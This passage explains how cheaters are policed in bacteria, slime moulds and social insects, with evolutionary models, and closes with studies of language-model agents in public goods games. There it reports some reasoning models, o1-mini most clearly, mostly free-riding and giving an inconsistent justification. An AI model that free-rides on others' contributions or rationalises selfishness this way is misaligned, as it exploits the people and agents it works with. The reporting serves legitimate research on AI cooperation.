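Velicer, Kroos and Lenski described the first cheaters in this species in 2000. Some came from lines that had grown for 1,000 generations in nutrient-rich liquid, where they never needed to make fruiting bodies. Others had a mutation in the signalling gene *asgB* or *csgA*. These strains are obligate cheaters. They produce too little of a signal that starts or guides development, so they make few or no spores alone. When mixed with cooperators, they respond to the cooperators' signals and turn a larger share of their cells into spores than the cooperators do.

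To measure cheating, Velicer's laboratory mixes two strains in known proportions and leaves them on agar without food for three to five days. The researchers then heat the cells to 50°C for two hours, which kills everything except the spores. They spread the spores on plates with and without an antibiotic that only one of the strains can survive, and count the colonies that grow. The cheater's relative fitness is

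W = log₁₀(cheater spores ÷ cheater cells at the start) − log₁₀(cooperator spores ÷ cooperator cells at the start)

A cheater does better than its partner if W is above zero. Researchers measure the group's output separately, as the total number of spores.

Eisner, Velicer and Yu (2022) report a typical result in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*. A cheater strain that made up 1% of the cells produced about 25% of the spores. Each cheater cell was therefore 33 times as likely as a cooperator cell to leave a spore, which gives a W of about 1.5. If that advantage held, cheaters would make up 92% of the population after a second round of starvation and 99.7% after a third. In practice, the advantage shrinks as cheaters spread, because fewer cells make the signals.

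### Populations that cheaters destroyed

According to the laboratory's page *MyxoEE-2*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) used three genetically different cheaters in mixed populations, each cheater starting at 1% of the cells. In each of five cycles, the populations grew in rich broth and then starved on agar for five days.

The outcome depended on the cheater. Some cheaters coexisted with the cooperators because the cheaters' advantage fell as they became common. In other cases the population crashed, and the cheater died out while the cooperators survived. Cheaters can also destroy the whole population, as Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*.

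As in the *lasR* crashes, cheaters reduce the cooperation they depend on, so few spores form and the next cycle starts with a small population. A few surviving cooperators may be able to rebuild it, but cheaters alone can't because they make hardly any spores without help. Such a crash can remove a cheater without policing, but it may also kill off the cooperators.

### A cheater whose descendant cooperated

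Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that most of the mixed populations died out, but one recovered by producing a new cooperative strain that left more survivors than either original strain. The researchers, who had not planned to study such a recovery, named the strain Phoenix. They sequenced its genome and found that it descended from the cheater.

The cheater had acquired 14 mutations during its long growth in rich liquid. Phoenix had the same 14 and one more, as *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* (2017) explains. The extra mutation disabled Pxr, a small RNA that normally prevents cells from making fruiting bodies while food is plentiful. In the cheater, Pxr had stayed active even during starvation, so disabling it let the cells develop again.

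Phoenix appeared after the cheater had caused a crash. Few cooperators were left to exploit, so a cheater that regained the ability to make spores alone would have had a very large advantage. The original cooperators had also helped make Phoenix possible, because without their signals the cheater would have left too few descendants for a rare mutation to arise.

Phoenix then displaced the original cooperator, and its parent strain could not cheat on it. This is a single case, in which one mutation was enough to repair the defect. Recovery would probably be harder for a cheater that had lost a signalling gene completely.

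### Cooperators that evolved beside a cheater

Manhes and Velicer wanted to see how cooperators would evolve if the cheater couldn't change. Their laboratory's page *MyxoEE-5* describes the design. They started four populations from a cooperative strain resistant to an antibiotic. In each of 20 cycles, the cells grew in liquid and then starved together with a cheater sensitive to the antibiotic.

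After each round of starvation, the researchers killed the cheaters with the antibiotic. The cooperators survived and kept any useful mutations. The researchers then added fresh cheaters of the original strain, so the cooperators faced the same strain in every round.

The cheater did better than the cooperators within mixed groups at the start, but by the end the evolved cooperators did better than the cheater. They could also suppress other cheater strains they had never encountered, so they had not simply adapted to one strain's peculiarities.

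Manhes and Velicer tested whether the cooperators had just become better at making spores regardless of which other cells were present. They made the evolved populations compete with their ancestor, both with and without the cheater. Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011) reports that most of the populations strongly outcompeted the ancestor only when the cheater was present. Much of their evolution was therefore a response to cheaters. The researchers also found that the evolved cells were particularly harmful to the cheater, whereas a general-purpose toxin might harm all competitors equally.

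They then mixed the evolved cells, the ancestor and the cheater together. The ancestor produced far more spores in this mixture than it did with the cheater alone. This is the best reason to call the behaviour policing, because it benefited a strain that was still vulnerable to cheating. The noble resistors in the slime mould, by contrast, protected only their own share of the spores.

### Why the policing is selfish

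Manhes and Velicer called the policing selfish because the cells that suppressed the cheater gained directly from doing so and gave up none of their own reproduction to protect others. The ancestor benefited as a side effect. The term means something slightly different in insects, where selfish police also cheat.

Populations that had become immune to cheating could now cheat on their own ancestor, and some could also exploit the original cheater. These populations could suppress the original cheater, but they produced fewer spores than before when no cheater was present.

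This policing might not last outside the laboratory. Manhes and Velicer added the cheater again in every cycle, so suppressing it always benefited the cooperators. In a natural population, successful policing could make cheaters so rare that it brought little benefit, while the loss of spores would remain. Cooperators that didn't police might then spread, which would allow cheaters to increase again. The experiment didn't test this, because the cheater never became rare.

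The evolved cells helped the ancestor when the cheater was in the group, but some of them exploited the ancestor when the cheater was absent.

### How the suppression might work

Nobody has established how the evolved cells suppress the cheater. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a review of cooperation in *M. xanthus*, says biologists suspect an inhibitory substance, and notes that the species can kill other cells with antibiotics and similar compounds. Velicer said at the time that he wanted to find out whether the cells made a compound especially harmful to the cheater or used some other mechanism.

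Cooperators can also suppress a cheater by giving it less to exploit. Eisner and colleagues found a strain with a mutation in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The mutation lets cells form fruiting bodies while some food remains. When the researchers mixed this strain with the cheater that had risen from 1% to 25% among ordinary cooperators, the cheater lost its advantage. The mutant made far more spores than ordinary cooperators did, and the cheater made fewer than it had when mixed with ordinary cooperators.

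Eisner and colleagues suggest that the mutant may need less of the early signals and so produce less of them. If so, the cheater fails because its partner doesn't supply the help it needs, and no cell has to attack it.

This explanation fits the 2011 results less well. In the three-way mixture, the ancestor was still making the usual signals, which the cheater could have used. If the evolved cells had only withheld their own signals, it is hard to see why the ancestor would have done so much better. However, the evolved cells might have helped the ancestor by providing more of some signal, so its gain doesn't prove that they poisoned the cheater. Researchers could test for a poison by growing the cheater in liquid taken from the evolved cells, although this would miss a toxin that passes only by contact.

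### Resistance without any cheaters

Cooperators can also evolve resistance to cheating by accident. Schaal, Yu and colleagues took cooperative strains from nine populations that had evolved on food-rich agar for 40 two-week cycles. During that time the populations met no known cheaters and never starved, so they did not use the cooperative behaviour that cheaters exploit. Each strain had acquired no more than 20 mutations.

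The team mixed each strain with a *csgA* cheater at 1% of the cells. The cheater did worse against eight of the nine strains than against their common ancestor, and it failed to cheat on two. Its W against those two was −0.7 and −2.1, so a cheater cell was about a fifth as likely as a cooperator cell to leave a spore when mixed with one strain and less than a hundredth as likely with the other. Each of these two strains differed from the ancestor by only ten mutations.

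The policing in the 2011 experiment seems unlikely to have been an accident of this kind. If each population had a two in nine chance of becoming resistant by accident, at least three of the four would do so only about 4% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of populations evolved under different conditions, but it suggests that repeated exposure to a cheater mattered. Accidental resistance also wouldn't explain why the ancestor benefited in the three-way mixture, unless the accident had produced something harmful to cheaters.

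In nature, *M. xanthus* cheaters may more often fail because other strains harm any foreign strain. Schaal, Yu and colleagues mixed the same cheater with 23 strains collected from soil around the world, and it produced few or no spores with any of them. A cooperative laboratory strain produced none with them either, so the wild strains were not responding to cheating. Wild strains often kill each other with toxins, and the strain in the minority nearly always loses. A new cheater is usually in the minority, so it may be able to exploit only its close relatives.

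Even close relatives may be safe from cheaters under some conditions. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer grew two cheaters and a cooperator in either rich or poor food before mixing them. One cheater could not cheat if the cooperator had been grown in poor food. The other failed to cheat only when both it and the cooperator had been grown in poor food. Poor food didn't change how many spores any strain made alone, so it must have affected how the strains interacted. Most laboratory tests use well-fed cells and may therefore overstate how much cheating happens in soil, where food is often scarce.

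### Letting the cheater evolve too

The biggest limitation of the 2011 experiment is that the cheaters could not evolve, because the researchers replaced them in every cycle. In a natural population, cheaters would also acquire mutations, and selection would favour any that let them tolerate or avoid the policing. The experiment therefore shows that cooperators can evolve to beat a fixed cheater, but not that they can stay ahead of one that is also evolving. Replacing the cheaters also meant that the cooperators couldn't drive them extinct, so the experiment doesn't show whether policing could eliminate cheaters.

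The experiment that produced Phoenix did let the cheater evolve, but it lasted only five cycles and the researchers hadn't designed it to study new mutations. The cheater's descendant became a cooperator, which was a good response to a shortage of cooperators but is little evidence of how a cheater would respond to policing.

Later *Myxococcus* experiments haven't filled this gap. The laboratory's list *MyxoEE publications*, which runs to 2024, includes no study designed to let cooperators and cheaters evolve together. In *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* (2021), *M. xanthus* evolved beside cooperators, cheaters or hostile strains, but the researchers again kept the partners from evolving. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues studied what happens when few or many cells survive to start each cycle in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution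 of cooperative traits* (2026).

One unpublished experiment, described on the laboratory's page *New MyxoEEs*, may come closer. It tests how migration between groups affects their diversity. In one version, each group began with several strains from the same natural fruiting body. Such strains sometimes include ones that develop badly alone and depend on their neighbours, so cheaters and cooperators could have evolved together in some of the groups. The page doesn't report whether they did.

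Zhang, Buckling and colleagues (2009), in *Coevolution between Cooperators and Cheats in a Microbial System*, reported that cooperators and cheats evolved in response to each other in another bacterium, the biofilm-forming *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In theory, such a contest can continue indefinitely. In the slime mould lines that evolved among strangers, cooperators resisted cheaters that had been free to evolve alongside them. Both results make it plausible that *Myxococcus* cooperators could keep up with an evolving cheater, though not necessarily by policing it.

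## When policing keeps cheaters rare and when it fails

In the *Myxococcus* experiment, the cells that suppressed the cheater also left more spores themselves. Policing doesn't always benefit the individuals that do it so directly. It can take their time or resources, while the whole group benefits, including members that did nothing. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank proposed a simple model in 1995 to find out when selection would still favour policing.

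### Frank's model of mutual policing

Members of a group compete for a shared resource, and their competition reduces what the group produces. Each member can also spend some of its own resources on policing, which limits competition for everyone. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, gives an individual's fitness, w, as

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)(z/Z)] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

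Here z is how selfishly the individual competes, and Z is the average for its group. Similarly, a is how much the individual invests in policing, A is the group's average, and c is the cost of each unit of policing.

The first bracket is the individual's share of the group's output. Policing protects a fraction A of the resource, and members divide that fraction equally. They compete for the rest, and a member twice as selfish as the average gets twice the average share of it. The individual also loses ca through its own policing. The second bracket is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced selfishness, (1 − A)Z, rises.

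Suppose nobody polices. If an individual becomes slightly more selfish, its group's average rises by r times as much, because relatives tend to carry the same gene. The individual gets a larger share of a smaller output. The two effects balance when

(1 − r)(1 − z)/z = r

which gives z = 1 − r. Everyone is then equally selfish, and each individual's fitness is 1 − (1 − r), or simply r. In this model, r is an individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. In a group of N unrelated members it is therefore 1/N and not zero.

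Now suppose a rare mutant invests a small amount, δ, in policing. The average investment in its group is rδ, so its fitness is

(1 − cδ) × [1 − (1 − rδ)(1 − r)]

For small δ, this is greater than r when

r < 1 − c

Policing therefore spreads more easily when relatedness is low. Suppose c is 0.2 and the mutant invests 0.1 in policing. In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 0.1, selfishness is 0.9 and everyone starts with a fitness of 0.1. The mutant's policing raises the group's output by 9%, from 0.100 to 0.109. The mutant loses 2% of its fitness by policing but still ends up with about 0.107, so policing spreads.

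In a group of very close relatives, with r at 0.9, selfishness is only 0.1 and fitness starts at 0.9. The mutant again raises output by 0.009, but this is now a gain of just 1%. It loses 2% by policing, which leaves it with about 0.891, less than it started with. Policing can improve little here because close relatives already restrain themselves.

This result depends on the model's assumption that policing reduces fitness by a fixed percentage. Two per cent of a fitness of 0.1 is a much smaller loss than 2% of 0.9, so policing reduces fitness least in the most selfish groups. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, removed this assumption and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

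If the mutant in the example always lost 0.02 by policing, it would lose more than the 0.009 it gained in either group. With r at 0.5, its policing would raise output by 0.025, which is more than it lost. Policing would spread only when r was between about 0.28 and 0.72. On this view, policing matters most where relatedness is modest, because when relatedness is lower, most of the benefit goes to non-relatives, and when it is higher, there is too little selfishness to police.

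El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing never becomes complete if it can't restore everything that selfishness destroys. Large groups and competition between relatives make policing harder to evolve. But policing persists more easily than it starts, which might help explain why Cape honeybees still police after losing the usual relatedness benefit. *The evolution of competition and policing* (2007), which tracks genes for both competition and policing, similarly finds that selection within groups opposes costly policing while selection between groups favours it.

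In Frank's model of mutual policing, all of the benefit comes from higher output. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) treats egg-eating by workers separately, because it shifts reproduction from workers to the queen and selection can favor it even if the colony produces nothing extra. This second explanation led biologists to look for policing in honeybees. Both explanations predict more policing at low relatedness, so finding that pattern in wasps doesn't tell us which is right.

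### Does policing make individuals less selfish?

In the basic model, policing can spread until it suppresses selfish behaviour completely, but individuals' underlying tendency to compete rises towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]. For the ten unrelated members, this limit is 11.25, compared with 0.9 before policing. Such a group would collapse if policing suddenly stopped. Frank compares its members to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until they come to the surface.

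Selfishness increases in this version of the model because it has no drawback for the individual. When Frank adds one, strong policing makes selfishness a waste of resources, so it tends to decline. This result is closer to the acquiescence of honeybee workers, most of which don't try to lay eggs.

Some kinds of policing work only if the target responds. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López et al., 2013) models plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Plasmids can limit each other's copying, but in the model, stable restraint evolved only when plasmids both policed and obeyed. A plasmid that ignored the limit could make more copies of itself. A honeybee worker can't escape policing this way, because other workers can eat her egg whatever she does.

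### Who pays for the policing?

A second-order free rider cooperates but leaves policing to others. It gets the same protection as the individuals that police, without using its own resources on policing. If these free riders take over, policing disappears and ordinary cheaters can return.

The police can still come out ahead if enough of the benefit returns to them or their relatives. Frank shows this with a model of ostracism in which members interact over two periods. Some act selfishly in the first, and cooperators can pay to expel them. Those who remain then have a more cooperative group in the second period. Policing can start to spread when

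c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

Here c is how much an individual loses by policing, d is how much it loses by cooperating, and K is how much the second period matters relative to the first. If d is 0.3, r is 0.1 and the two periods matter equally, policing spreads when c is below about 0.29. If the second period matters five times as much as the first, the limit rises to about 1.43. Policing can therefore spread despite a larger loss if the police will spend a long time in the improved group. In a group of n unrelated members, however, each one gets back only 1/n of the benefit of its own policing, so free riding remains a problem in large groups.

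Honeybees largely avoid the problem because policing takes so little time. A worker gains 0.10 in relatedness when a queen's son replaces another worker's son. The filmed tree wasps took about 40 seconds to eat an egg, and if honeybees take about as long, a worker that ignored the egg would save less than a minute. Spending that time on her own reproduction would gain her little, because other workers would probably eat her eggs.

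Workers may have given up more by policing when it first evolved. Narraway (2010), in *The hidden cost of altruistic policing*, points out that workers that police are less likely to lay eggs. In a colony where most workers laid, the first workers to police would have given up sons that had a good chance of surviving. In the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris*, by contrast, most of the workers that ate eggs had active ovaries. A laying bumblebee that leaves the policing to others may lose space or food that her own offspring could have used.

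The police also benefit directly in *Myxococcus* and in the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*. In the ant, the gamergate benefits by keeping her position, while the low-ranking ants that help her benefit through their relatives instead.

If *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cooperators really police with cyanide, second-order free riding could be a serious problem for them. A cooperator that resisted cyanide without making it would save the resources needed to produce it, and in one set of experiments, cells that couldn't make cyanide because they lacked the *hcnC* gene did grow faster. But in each culture, either all the cooperators made cyanide or none did, so the experiments don't show whether non-producers would spread among producers.

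Frank finds that when members have different amounts of resources, the well-off do most of the policing because they have more to spare. In one example with c at 0.1, members with 7.5% more resources than average invest twice the average amount in policing, and members with 7.5% less invest nothing. At equilibrium everyone in the model has the same fitness, even though the weak may appear to be free riding.

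### Police that cheat

Police that also cheat have another reason to stop rival cheaters, since this leaves them more cooperators to exploit. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán modeled such police in 2011 with the "corruption game". *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) describes and extends the game.

Individuals meet in pairs. Each one either cooperates or cheats, and either punishes cheats or doesn't, so there are four types. In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's simulations, two cooperators get 2 each. A cheat gets 4 from a cooperator, which loses 1, and two cheats get nothing. A punisher loses 0.2 for punishing a cheat. The punished cheat loses p, or q if it is also a punisher.

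Corrupt police can persist when

p > q + 0.2

In a population of corrupt police, an ordinary cheat loses p at every meeting. Corrupt police lose only q for cheating, plus 0.2 for punishing the other individual. They therefore do better than ordinary cheats as long as q is more than 0.2 below p.

If p is 6 and q is 4, the population can settle at about 38% corrupt police and 62% cooperators that don't punish. The average payoff is about 0.85, compared with 0 if everyone cheated and 2 if everyone cooperated. Corrupt police therefore do some good here, because ordinary cheats could take over without them.

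Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin then added a transfer of 0.01 from non-punishers to police. In the original game, cooperators that punish and cooperators that don't do equally well when nobody cheats, so chance can remove the honest police. The transfer gives honest police a slight advantage in that situation. Honest policing is then stable if p and q are both greater than 2, which is the extra amount an individual gets by cheating a cooperator.

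It is harder to explain how honest policing would begin. A simulation that started with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ended in universal cheating or corruption. When it started with corrupt police instead, up to 80% of runs ended with honest police, most often when punishments were harsh and fell about equally on police and others. Honest policing also depends on contributions from cooperators, which creates a new opportunity for free riding. Cooperators that don't contribute can spread by chance while cheats are absent, and without the contributions honest policing is no longer stable.

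In another model, Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues (2018, *Hypocrisy and Corruption*) found that large differences in power led to a selfish minority that kept everyone else cooperating. When power was more equal, the whole group shared the punishing.

The bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* comes close to the corrupt outcome, in which workers that police also cheat. Laying workers do much of the egg-eating, although few adult males are workers' sons. But the corruption game applies only if layers that police lose fewer of their own eggs than layers that don't, and the counts of eaten eggs don't show this. Policing looks more honest in an ant of the genus *Diacamma*. When Kawabata and Tsuji put ants with developed ovaries into established colonies, ants with inactive ovaries attacked them.

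### Is enforcement central to cooperation?

Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation at every level of life, from genes in a genome to partnerships between species. One of their examples is the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome of fruit flies and can make them sterile. Researchers first detected it in one fly species in the 1970s, and American populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. Another example is the bobtail squid, which has several ways to keep out bacteria that don't produce light for it.

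Ågren and colleagues also built six models, each based on a different kind of cooperation. Without enforcement, selfishness damaged cooperation in all of them. Enforcement could evolve in all six over a wide range of conditions, though it was less likely to evolve or less effective when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. The models don't show how often enforcement has evolved in nature.

The examples have a similar limitation because they come from systems where researchers looked for enforcement. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that biologists may also underestimate enforcement, because where it works well there is little cheating to see. That is reasonable, and honeybees are an example. But it also makes the thesis hard to test, since an absence of cheating could equally mean that relatives restrain themselves. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by removing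 the enforcement or introducing a cheater.

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, object to the definition. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020), in *Reply to*, say that Engelhardt and Taborsky accept the main argument but find the word "enforcement" problematic and want to separate manipulating a partner by helping it from manipulating it by harming it. Ågren and colleagues find no merit in either point.

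The definition is broad enough to include choosing a better partner, as well as penalties such as the slime mould's *dimA* effect, which may not involve any action by other cells. The thesis could therefore be right even if policing by group members were fairly uncommon. Ågren and colleagues themselves say that cooperation in microbes may depend on relatedness more than in any other system.

### The cases side by side

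The table leaves out the slime mould, because none of its main restraints on cheating is clearly policing.

| Case | Who polices | Why it pays them | Cue | Target | How fast | Cheating that survives | How cheaters escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Workers | Queen's sons are closer relatives than other workers' sons | Unidentified difference between eggs | Eggs | Half gone in 27 minutes | About 1% of workers' eggs | Anarchists lay eggs that workers seldom remove |
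| Tree wasp | Queen and workers | Queen favours her own sons; workers' reason is uncertain | Unclear | Eggs and laying workers | Half gone in 40 minutes | About 8% of workers' eggs | Workers lay many eggs |
| Bumblebee (*B. terrestris*) | Queen and workers, many of them layers | Favours their own offspring | Egg and surrounding wax | Eggs | Two-thirds gone in 20 minutes | About 7% of workers' eggs | Workers sometimes kill the queen |
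| *Dinoponera* ant | Gamergate and low-ranking workers | Gamergate keeps her position; workers help closer relatives | Gamergate's secretion | Challenger | Up to four days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Clonal raider ant | Workers | Probably keeps the colony's breeding cycle on time | Probably hydrocarbons | Fertile worker | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| African honeybees with Cape parasites | Host workers | Parasites are unrelated and kill the colony | Unclear | Parasites and their eggs | 20–39% of young parasites lost per day | Enough to kill many colonies | Eggs evade policing; parasites lay away from the queen and move between colonies |
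| *Pseudomonas* (disputed) | Cells that make cyanide | Protects their share of digested protein | None; the poison would harm cells without resistance | Cheater cells | No effect found in one to three days | Cheaters often level off at 20% or more | May switch on resistance |
| *Myxococcus* in the laboratory | Evolved cooperators | They leave more spores | Unknown | Cheater cells | Within one round of starvation | Cheater does worse than the police | Not tested, because the cheater couldn't evolve |

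The figures aren't fully comparable, because the bee and wasp figures measure egg survival, while the *Pseudomonas* figure is the cheaters' share of the population. Even so, the insects with the lowest egg survival all destroy eggs soon after they are laid.

### Conditions for keeping cheaters rare

These cases suggest that policing keeps cheaters rare when members have an incentive to police, a cue that cheaters can't easily fake, and a way to act that takes little effort and works before a cheater benefits. Policing is also more likely to last if cheaters can't leave a group they have damaged. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

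The evidence is broadest for the importance of a motive. In the comparison of 90 species, workers' sons were far rarer where relatedness gave workers a reason to police. Relatedness isn't the only possible motive, since clonal raider ants kill nestmates that are genetically identical to them. Policing can stop when the motive disappears. Honeybee workers normally stop eating each other's eggs once their colony has no queen, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that some workers of two Asian honeybee species exploit this by laying eggs in unrelated queenless colonies. The Cape honeybee colony that left workers' eggs alone may also have lacked a motive, but it was only one colony, and other Cape colonies do police.

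Policing fails when the police can't recognise the cheater, even if they have a strong motive, as happens in the African hosts of the Cape clone. Anarchistic workers' eggs also survive in colonies that remove ordinary workers' eggs. In both cases the cue seems to have failed, although researchers haven't identified it. The best evidence that a cue can be hard to fake comes from the desert ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli*, in which the smell that provokes attacks is tied to active ovaries. Clear failures therefore support the need for recognition, but the evidence for a reliable cue comes mainly from this one species.

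Timing matters because policing can come too late to undo a cheater's gain. Honeybee workers eat each other's eggs but raise any larvae that hatch, so they have only about three days to police. Female larvae can also cheat by becoming queens when the colony needs workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers explain that honeybee workers prevent this by controlling the larvae's food, and only about 0.01% of females become queens. Their model predicts about 56% if the larvae could choose. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so workers can't control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% do, which matches the model's prediction for colonies whose queen mates once. Workers kill the surplus queens, but by then the colony has lost the workers they could have been.

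In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, normal queens grow in larger cells, but a few larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens that a colony raises but head only 22% of colonies. A dwarf queen is about a twentieth as likely to head a colony as a normal queen, and 0.6% of larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens. Late policing can evidently still discourage cheating if it falls mostly on the cheaters. The evidence for policing early comes mainly from these stingless bees and the honeybee, and it is stronger for preventing waste than for deterring cheaters.

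The evidence about how the effort of policing affects it comes mostly from models. Egg-eating is common and takes little effort, which fits the models, but none of the insect experiments described here changed the effort required to see whether workers policed less. In the *Myxococcus* experiment, cheaters never became rare enough to test whether policing would last once it brought little benefit. The effect of effort may be easier to test in bacteria. *A toxin-mediated policing system in Bacillus optimizes division of labor* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible system for this, in which a toxin penalises cells that don't make a public good.

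Confining cheaters to the groups they damage can restrain them even without policing. Some slime mould cheaters can't make spores on their own. They spread when researchers mix the cells thoroughly each generation, but they seem to be absent from wild groups of close relatives. In *Myxococcus*, Kalathera and colleagues found that letting only a few cells start each new cycle favoured just two of the four cooperative traits they studied, growth and fruiting body formation. Confinement may therefore protect some kinds of cooperation better than others.

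When cheaters can move, they may outlive the groups they exploit. The long-lived cheater lineage of the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* seems to move between colonies, and so does the Cape honeybee clone. But the clone's eggs also evade policing, so we can't tell from its success which advantage matters more. Beekeepers could help find out by comparing infested apiaries where hives are moved with similar ones where they aren't.

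## Experiments with AI agents that can punish free riders

Researchers have borrowed a game from economics to find out whether AI agents police each other. The players are language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Each one receives the rules in writing and replies with its move. The researchers set how much an agent must give up to police another, and they can read the reasons an agent gives for its choice.

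### One round of the public goods game

Suppose four players each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of how much each contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 80 tokens to 128 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.

Now suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The pool grows from 60 to 96, so everyone receives 24. The contributors finish with 24 tokens each, but the free rider still has its original 20 and finishes with 44. It has gained 12 tokens by not contributing. In general,

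payoff = (e − c) + αS/N

where e is the number of tokens each player starts with, c is the player's own contribution, S is the group's total contribution, N is the number of players and α is the multiplier. If α is between 1 and N, the group does best when everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing.

Some versions add a second stage in which players can punish each other. For example, each player might get another 20 tokens, with each token spent on punishment removing three from another player. If the three contributors each spend two tokens on punishing the free rider, it loses 18 and finishes with 46, less than the 52 it would have had by contributing. The contributors finish with 42. A contributor that left the punishing to the other two would finish with 44, gaining two tokens by second-order free riding.

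### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to play with punishment. They adapted a human experiment that Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006. In each round, an agent first joins one of two groups, each with its own pool. Members of the sanctioning group can spend tokens from a separate fund of 20 to reward or punish each other, while the other group has no sanctions. Each token spent adds one to another member's payoff or subtracts three from it. In the human experiment, many people avoided the sanctioning group at first, but about 93% had joined it by the end.

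Seven agents played for 15 rounds with the same multiplier of 1.6. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated and 40 if everyone free-rode. Agents could see what others had contributed, but their labels changed every round, so they couldn't track a free rider from one round to the next. They couldn't exchange messages, and the prompts did not suggest a goal.

The team compared four ordinary models with three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort.

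| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-rode (gave 5 or less) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
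| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the results into four patterns. The four ordinary models became increasingly cooperative. Cooperation in o1-mini's games declined until agents contributed nothing. o3-mini at low and medium effort kept giving about the same amount whatever happened. The games with o1-preview and with o3-mini at high effort alternated between cooperation and free riding.

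The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" is true of only some of them. Three of the five reasoning set-ups chose the sanctioning group less than half the time, and only two of those three, o1-mini and o1-preview, mostly free-rode. Because of their price, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played a single game, while the other set-ups each played five, so o1-mini is the clearest case. In one round, its stated reason for contributing nothing was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, although it had chosen that group itself.

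The cooperative models hardly punished anyone. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 20 rewards for every punishment, whereas the people in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded. But the ordinary models never free-rode, so there was little to punish. The experiment can't show whether the threat of punishment kept their contributions high or they would have contributed anyway. GPT-4o-mini's behavior suggests they would have contributed anyway, since it chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time and still never free-rode. Adding a committed free rider to a group of cooperative agents would better test their willingness to punish.

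### When punishment lowers contributions

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measured the effect of punishment by running the same game with and without it, using small models that anyone can download. Four agents played ten rounds with the same stakes as in the worked example, and in one version they could give up a point to remove three from another player.

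In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions. With these AI agents, it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of an agent's starting points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

The agents punished each other heavily relative to what they could earn. With the typical model, each agent spent an average of 2.5 points a round on punishment, which removed another 7.5 points from other agents. Each agent therefore lost about ten points a round on average, when full cooperation would gain it only 12. There was also less free riding to correct than in human groups. Without punishment, seven of 11 models contributed more at the end than at the start, whereas people usually contribute less as the game goes on.

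Small changes to the prompt can also alter the results. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two possible actions in the prompt for a two-player game, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A finding from one model and one prompt may therefore not hold for AI agents in general.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tended to punish low contributors. Punished agents rarely retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 for every size of model. People often retaliate, so agents may be easier to police in this respect, but an agent that doesn't react to punishment may not learn from it either.

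### Punishment and shared rules in a fishing village

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the consequences of selfishness harder to calculate. Their agents play villagers who fish in the same lake. Each round, they choose how hard to fish and whether to give up some of their own resources to punish someone. They also see how well some of their neighbours are doing, and they propose and vote on a rule for the village. Fish that remain in the lake reproduce, so overfishing leaves fewer fish for later rounds. A village collapses when the fish run out or the first villager starves.

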